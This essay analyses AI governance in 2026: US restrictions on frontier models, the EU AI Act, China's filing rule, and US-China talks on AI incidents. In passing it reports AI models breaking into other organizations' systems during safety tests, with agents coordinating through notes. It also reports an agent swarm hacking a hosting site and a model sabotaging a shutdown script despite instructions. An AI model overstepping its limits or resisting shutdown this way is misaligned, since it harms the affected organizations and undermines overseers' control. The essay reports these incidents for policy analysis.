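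The treatment of GPT-5.6 suggests that officials were concerned with what the model could do more than with who was ahead. They made an informal request, so export law did not dictate whom the restriction covered. They could have asked OpenAI to refuse only foreigners, but they limited the model to about 20 partners, which excluded almost all Americans too. The terms for lifting the order on Anthropic also fit this explanation, since they concerned safeguards and reporting, and foreigners regained access to Fable 5 on the same day as Americans.

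I think the nationality rule mostly reflects the law available. That doesn't mean officials were concerned only with what the model could do, regardless of who had it. They named Chinese and Russian intelligence as the users they feared, and American organizations were the first to get Mythos 5 back. The evidence best supports the view that officials feared what the model could do in hostile hands and were willing to keep it from friendly users for a few weeks as well.

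The government may also have held a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. The limits on OpenAI show that bad relations with Anthropic were not the whole reason, but the government made a request to OpenAI before its launch, whereas it threatened Anthropic with prosecution after the company had already launched.

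### A kill switch

Foreign customers mainly noticed that an American official could turn off their software on a Friday evening. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British research institute Chatham House, called American policy volatile and said it undercut global safety and governance.

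Competitors used the opportunity, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the city of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and that the Japanese company Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." Graylin and Rosenwasser see all these releases as responses to the order. It is unlikely that the models themselves were developed in response, since training one takes longer than a day or two, but the companies could certainly have chosen their timing and slogans in response.

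They also argue that the order undermined American leadership, because it gave every government that saw it a reason to depend less on American AI. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate." If officials cared only about America's position, the order was a damaging way to protect it. But officials may not have foreseen the damage, since they might not have known that Anthropic would have to shut out everyone.

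### The review system since August

Officials finished the voluntary framework at the start of August and presented it at the White House on 4 August to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration did not publish it, although Trump's order had classified only the tests and the threshold. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official explaining that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" the details. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including whether participating companies may share their models with foreign governments. That question matters to Britain, whose testers have examined American models before release.

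The known details come from people who attended or heard about the meeting. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though a source said officials had not clearly defined either phrase. Companies may submit a model for up to 30 days, in a form close to the one they will release. Officials from several agencies examine it in a secure environment that logs every use.

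Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. This is odd if the aim is to catch dangers before release, because only open releases are irreversible. The exemption makes more sense if the aim is power, since the most worrying open models come from Chinese companies that would not submit them. But American open models are apparently exempt too, and some of their developers would rather be included because customers may prefer models that look government-approved.

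A review just before release also comes late for some dangers. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had broken into other organizations' systems during safety tests. OpenAI traced its case to agents that were evaluating an unreleased model and had left notes for one another and shared partial attacks. A review might help if, as Axios reported, it limits the company's own staff in using the model during the review, but that restriction would last at most a month.

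How voluntary the system is depends on what happens to a company that stays out. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in Trump's order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the result a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only the companies may read it. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would give the task to a civilian agency. Anthropic has also asked for a law, and says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through an open process that is the same for everyone.

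### The European Union's rules

The European Union has such a law, although European companies do not lead the field. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They have to evaluate and attack their own models to find weaknesses, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, although developers do not need permission before release.

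A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Since this is hard to measure, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach this threshold in about 29 days. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission can also add smaller models and change the threshold.

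The definition moves with the frontier, which suggests relative concern under the line test, but Europe has no lead for such a line to protect. Its legislators seem to have used the frontier as a stand-in for danger they could not yet describe, reasoning that nobody has learned to handle the newest abilities. An American rule that covers only "state-of-the-art" models may rest on the same reasoning, so a moving line is weaker evidence of rivalry than the line test implies. The definition is flawed as a safety measure because a model doesn't become less dangerous when a better one comes out. The fixed presumption partly corrects this, since a model trained with 10²⁵ operations stays above the line however far the frontier moves.

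The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and open-weight models with systemic risk are not exempt. This is what one would expect if the EU were concerned with what models can do rather than who is ahead. But the Act also placed a fairly small burden on Europe's own industry, since most of the companies with the heaviest duties are American or Chinese. Some European governments did worry about their own developers, above all France about Mistral, and argued for lighter rules during the negotiations. The EU therefore gave up something by passing the Act, but much less than the United States would have by passing the same law.

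### China's filing requirement

China has the strictest rule about when a model can be released. A company has to pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it offers a generative AI service to the public. Products also have to display their filing numbers. Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 models that had completed the filing by the end of 2025. They take this as proof that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry, and that China is not racing without restraint.

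The first conclusion is sound, but the second needs more care because the assessment has mostly concerned content, including whether a model's answers respect the Communist Party's "core socialist values". A model can pass and still be very good at building exploits. The rule also covers only services offered to the public inside China. Beijing plainly feared what chatbots might tell its citizens, whichever country the chatbots came from. This is an absolute concern, but about a different danger from the one that worried Washington in June, so the two governments have less common ground than the similar form of their review systems suggests.

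### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before publishing *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the public faces no immediate threat, and that the weaknesses don't affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to resist future quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

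The US government had begun to act before the public knew about the discovery. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their own switch. The US government also briefed Britain, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. It too saw no immediate threat. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that protects much of online finance.

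A government or company that feared the danger itself would withhold the methods, since criminals could use them against anyone. Secrecy would also suit an intelligence agency. In the 1990s the United States wanted strong encryption at home and weak encryption abroad, and a weakness known only to Washington and its allies would have much the same effect while it lasted. The public statement counts against that motive because it warned Beijing and Moscow to replace their vulnerable systems, which they can do using the public post-quantum standards. A government that wanted only to exploit the weaknesses would have pressed the companies to keep quiet. But only those who have been briefed know which systems to repair first.

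The discoveries may not stay secret for long. Chinese models have mostly trailed American ones by four to eight months, so Chinese developers would have similar models between April and August 2027. The gap could be longer, because these discoveries came from unreleased models. Even so, organizations that take much longer than Anthropic and OpenAI to switch would be relying on nobody else finding the same mathematics.

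### The six tests applied

The table leaves out the cryptographic findings because companies made most of the decisions about them and it is too early to know what governments will do.

| Test | US directive, 12 June 2026 | GPT-5.6 limits and US review, 2026 | EU AI Act | China's filing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Absolute: a way round the safeguards | Absolute: stronger hacking models | Absolute: fear of large-scale harm | Absolute: fear of harmful content |
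| **Target** | Mixed: foreigners only, but allies as well as rivals | Absolute: American companies and most of their customers | Absolute: any developer selling in the Union | Absolute: any service for the Chinese public |
| **Line** | Unclear: two named models | Unclear: the threshold is secret | Mixed: a fixed amount of computing and a moving definition | Unclear: public use, whatever the capability |
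| **Foreign availability** | Unclear: officials did not say whether other models mattered | Unclear: open-weight models are apparently outside | Unclear: foreign models are covered only inside the Union | Unclear: foreign services are covered only inside China |
| **Condition** | Mixed: it did not wait for China, but left American use legal | Absolute: no rival had to follow | Absolute: no rival had to follow | Absolute: no rival had to follow |
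| **Terms** | Unclear: nothing offered to a rival | Unclear: nothing offered to a rival | Unclear: no bargain with a rival | Unclear: no bargain with a rival |

The American controls on models were more absolute than those on chips, though the same department wrote both. They also involved a real sacrifice, because Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were among the best products American industry had, whereas Nixon gave up germ weapons that most of his officials did not want. But the government kept Fable 5 off the market for only 18 days and GPT-5.6 for about two weeks, too short a time for a Chinese company to catch up. Officials have not yet had to choose between holding back a dangerous American model for many months and keeping the lead.

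## Talks between the United States and China on AI risk

In June 2026 the US government held back American models without asking China to do the same. Neither government can hold back models made by the other country's companies, so each depends partly on the other for protection from AI accidents and attacks. Their talks since 2024 have produced a dialogue, a promised channel for warnings and two statements about military use, but neither government has accepted a limit on the AI it may build.

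### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China did not discuss AI at a summit until 2023, when President Joe Biden met President Xi Jinping. In May 2024 officials from the two governments met in Geneva to discuss only AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on AI technology, so this first meeting on AI involved both safety and rivalry. The two governments planned further rounds but held none before Biden left office.

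Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, in November 2024 and affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control systems as well. The White House's account recorded only human control over the decision and a call to develop military AI prudently, which would still let software detect missile launches or recommend targets. The United States had already promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, so in Lima it gained a matching promise from China without making a new concession.

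### From Beijing to New York

President Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May, the two countries agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability." Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found "a mutually useful ambiguity" because the US government publicized deals while the Chinese government publicized a doctrine.

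Accounts of what the leaders decided about AI also differ. A research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* that the leaders agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. But Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the leaders discussed the idea without formalising it.

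Asia Times reported that when news came in July that the talks would take place in September, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for them because it feared losing the AI race. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the outputs of American models. China called the accusation groundless.

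Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Bessent said afterwards that the AI dialogue was now in place, and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The two men also lead their countries' trade negotiations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the AI and economic talks together. Having the same negotiators for both makes it easier to trade a concession on tariffs for one on safety, but a tariff dispute could also delay the safety talks.

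### Two versions of one agreement

Four days later, Xi was at the White House. Before they met, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China did too. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) cites Bloomberg's report that Trump expected no new guardrails. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi spoke that day about keeping AI under human control, so it is doubtful that he wanted to leave everything as it was.

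The White House published the results late on 25 September in its fact sheet on the visit, and the Chinese government published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **Purpose** | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
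| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term for AI, "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The choice of term matters little for a dialogue but would matter for a treaty, because a limit on superintelligence in researchers' narrower sense would not cover today's models.

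China's Foreign Ministry also announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the ministry's one-page statement gave few details and the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

### What a warning could achieve

Berkowitz pointed out that neither government had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would tell each other. The two governments may have in mind events like one in July 2026, when, according to Lim and Kok, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the model-hosting website Hugging Face. If such a swarm had broken into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an American attack.

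Suppose, as an invented example, that Beijing initially sees a 40 percent chance that the intrusion is deliberate. It expects the American government to call after nine in ten accidents, but also after half of deliberate attacks, as a cover story. A call then lowers Beijing's estimate to 27 percent. The estimate would fall to about 7 percent if the caller also supplied the agents' instructions and the addresses they were working from, and if an attacker would do that only one time in ten. Such details are more convincing than an assurance because they help the victim stop the intrusion.

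With the same numbers, silence raises the estimate from 40 to 77 percent. Once each side expects a call after an accident, silence suggests guilt. But a government may be silent because it doesn't know about the accident, since AI accidents are likely to begin on a company's computers. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private companies were a missing element of the plan. Unless companies report accidents to their own governments within hours, the channel could make some crises worse.

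Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks the system could work without strategic trust, because it only requires both sides to accept that they share vulnerabilities. He would add named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures. But a written procedure would help only if someone in Beijing had the authority to answer. In 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

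### Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He presented the talks as a way to guard against shared risks and avoid misunderstandings, but said the two sides "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to American chips.

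Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the two countries' "constructive" relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). According to Xinhua's Russian-language report, Xi proposed that the countries coordinate more closely to prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Xinhua does not report that Trump accepted the proposal.

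Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but he acknowledged that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that China's Foreign Ministry said Trump had called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but that the ministry described no specific safety mechanism.

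BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The official Chinese accounts don't support this, and Bessent did not mention it when he listed the trip's achievements the next day. BigGo Finance also reported that the leaders had agreed to maintain their tariff truce, while Reuters expected them to settle the truce's future in December. "Minimum guardrails" may loosely describe the military understanding that Bessent announced, but the report is poor evidence of any broader agreement on AI.

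It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place, since neither government appears to have confirmed it by early December. The American wording, "by November", might let officials count the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange, but the Chinese plan for a round "in November" suggests a separate session.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies at Trump's golf club near Miami. The known agenda is trade. The two countries still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Neither government has announced plans for an AI agreement.

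### What they agreed and what they left out

The agreement to exchange warnings is the best supported, because both governments published it in nearly the same words. The exchange of testing practice is less certain, since Bessent said only that he expected it. The September texts commit the two sides to exchanging views, which could range from sharing a method for testing hacking skills to reading out prepared statements.

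The military understanding rests mainly on an interview Bessent gave on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first rule would cover a drone choosing a target or software blocking a cyberattack, while the second might cover only the start of a war. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

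Neither government has announced any limit on how capable a model may become, what a company may release or how many chips it may use for training. Neither has offered to admit inspectors or agreed to slow down. Some prominent people wanted a slower pace, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who published an essay on 12 September calling for a slowdown to improve safety, though he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. Before the summit, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that the leaders might cooperate on its most dangerous risks. They have so far done less than that, because a warning about an incident does not prevent it.

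### "Nothing to do with competition"

In his interview, four days after the new chip limits, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But he denied that this rivalry affected the military understanding that no major operation should begin without a human, saying "there's nothing to do with competition" in that agreement.

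This is a reasonable claim about the rule itself. If both sides gain equally from the rule, neither has a reason to refuse it over relative gains. A leader also has good reasons to follow such a rule whatever the rival does, because a machine that could start a war on its own would threaten the US president's authority and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the army. The United States and China may therefore have promised not to do something neither wanted to do, much as Nixon gave up weapons that most of his officials considered useless.

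The claim weakens as the rule covers more decisions. Waiting for a human takes time, and delays matter most in air defence, drone combat and cyber defence. A country with better autonomous weapons would lose more by waiting. The word "major" may keep competition out of the agreement by excluding those uses, in which case competition determined what the agreement covers.

Checking compliance would also be hard. An inspector could establish that a human approved an attack, but not whether that person weighed the decision or simply accepted the software's recommendation. To learn more, the inspector would need to see how the command system works, which no army would show a rival. The difficulty of checking would matter a great deal for a ban on useful autonomous weapons, but less for a rule both sides want to follow anyway.

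Trump's refusal of wider rules is more openly competitive. The Straits Times reports that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But if both countries kept to equal limits, whichever was ahead at the start would stay ahead. His reasoning therefore depends on a further assumption, such as that China would cheat, that rules would slow American companies more than Chinese ones, or that the lead will grow if both sides go as fast as they can. He may also dislike regulation for reasons unrelated to China, since he resisted mandatory approval of new models at home too.

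China is behind in AI, and rules that slow the leader or spread its knowledge would help it catch up, so Xi's support for human control and shared rules doesn't show that he cares more about safety. Lim and Kok note that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. Both governments support the forms of cooperation that don't interfere with their own plans.

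### Safety work that rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers, ask which kinds of technical safety work rivals could do together without helping each other in harmful ways. They use "cooperation" to cover both coordination and collaboration. In coordination, states pursue a common goal separately, for example by signing a statement of principles. In collaboration, they work together, as American and British testers did on Kimi K3. The US–China agreements so far are coordination, except for the incident channel, which would require officials to work together during a crisis.

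They identify four dangers in such work: it could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in software that both sides use. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of making models safer, illustrates the first two dangers. People rate a model's answers, and developers train it to produce the kind the raters prefer. This reduces harmful answers but also makes the model more useful, so a state that taught the method to a rival would be helping it build a better product.

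Bucknall and colleagues find that research on verification and shared protocols may be best suited to cooperation. A protocol is an agreed procedure that specifies, for example, how many attempts a model gets at a task, which tools it may use and whether testers switch off its safeguards. Two countries that follow the same procedure can compare results without exchanging models. Bessent's "best practices" for testing could be protocols of this kind if they cover only procedure. Test questions and answers are more sensitive. A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon needs an answer key that could help someone build one, and a rival could use a set of hacking tasks to train a better hacking model.

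Verification research is also suitable for joint work, because a method for detecting a large training run does little to make a model more capable, and the two sides would trust it more if they had built it together. China would have less reason to suspect a device for tracking chips if its own engineers had checked the design. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested methods of measuring nuclear explosions in the 1980s, and Bucknall and colleagues say that work helped later arms control agreements. Research doesn't commit either side to accept inspections, so governments can begin it before they trust each other.

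In another Cold War example, the United States helped more directly. In the early 1960s it shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and both countries were safer if neither had an accidental explosion. A simple method of stopping an AI agent from copying itself might be a modern equivalent. The comparison has limits, because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, whereas a government that could reliably control its AI agents might use them much more boldly.

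American and Chinese scientists already work together a good deal. Since 2017, China has been the most common foreign partner for American researchers writing about AI safety, although most of these researchers' papers have no foreign co-author. Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits of each kind of cooperation for later work, so the safest subjects to share could also be the least useful.

### The dispute over AI arms control

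In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue against going further and agreeing to AI arms control. Michaela Dodge studies arms control at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that China wants AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts and agencies would make American companies obey. The other reason they give is that China is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up.

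The second of these reasons depends on the first. If China kept its side of an agreement to slow down, it would stay in second place, so it could gain on the United States only by cheating. Both reasons therefore depend on whether the United States could catch China cheating in time.

Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count. The same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector who looked at the computers would see no difference. They add that developers keep the workings of their models secret. They also cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in attacks on about 30 targets, a few of which succeeded. In their view, a government that sponsors such a campaign cannot be trusted to design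 rules for everyone else.

Dodge and Hochberg are right that no inspector can count harmful uses, but a treaty could limit something more visible, such as the size of training runs in large data centres. They reject ceilings on computing power as impossible to verify, yet they want Washington to deny China chips, remote access, software and skilled workers, and to control the chips already abroad. That policy also requires knowing where the chips are and who uses them. They cite smuggling and evasion as proof that a treaty would fail, but both also weaken the restrictions they propose. The stronger form of their argument is that a partly evaded embargo harms the United States less than a treaty that only Americans obey.

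Their advice to go "as quickly as possible" also fits badly with their own evidence of danger. They cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 even when testers had told it to allow the shutdown. They take this as a sign that controlling the spread of advanced AI is very important. But it is also a reason to worry about whichever country builds such systems first, and an embargo on China does not address that danger. They disclose that the section containing these tests and the "category error" argument came largely from Claude, and that they edited it. This doesn't affect whether the arguments are sound.

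Supporters of talks mostly argue for something much more modest than arms control. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, calls dialogue a matter of "self-preservation". *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that she wants to learn what China is doing, where it succeeds and fails, and what weaknesses the United States might exploit. Her concern is about who is ahead, and it is a reason to talk. Beijing has the same reason to attend, but also a reason to say as little as possible. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that the more open society would reveal more.

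*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. The objection about cheating is weak here, because a government that stayed silent or lied would gain no chips or models, and the other side would have given up none. The main danger is that officials could become complacent and point to the dialogue whenever someone asks for stronger protection.

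Ten days before the Washington summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) took a middle position, since its full title also advises against counting the two leaders out. The disagreement is partly about different proposals, because one can accept that Washington could not verify a cap on AI today and still want a warning line. But those who hope the talks will lead to real limits have to answer Dodge and Hochberg's objection about verification, which is a good reason to begin the joint research now.

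### The six tests applied

The table covers only what the two governments agreed or reportedly agreed.

| Test | Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Military understanding, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Unclear: no single event prompted it | Absolute: alarm over hacking models and AI agents | Unclear: no single event prompted it |
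| **Target** | Unclear: both governments, as in any pact | Unclear: both governments, as in any pact | Unclear: both governments, as in any pact |
| **Line** | Absolute: every decision to use nuclear weapons | Unclear: no definition of an incident | Unclear: no definition of a major action |
| **Foreign availability** | Unclear: other nuclear states did not matter to it | Unclear: it restricts no technology | Unclear: it restricts no technology |
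| **Condition** | Absolute: Washington had already made the promise alone | Unclear: it asks neither side to hold back | Unclear: each may have wanted the rule anyway |
| **Terms** | Absolute: the same for both | Absolute: the same for both | Absolute: the same for both |

No entry is relative, the opposite of the result for AI chips. But the two governments can easily offer equal terms when an agreement requires little of them, and they left out the measures that would affect who is ahead. Many entries are unclear because these agreements restrict so little.

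The United States proposed the incident channel, and this is stronger evidence that it is concerned about what models can do than the channel's modest terms suggest. American models are ahead, so American companies will probably encounter most new dangers first. If both countries reported honestly, the United States would give more warnings than it received, and each warning would tell China something about what American models can do. A government that cared only about its lead would have had little reason to propose such a channel.
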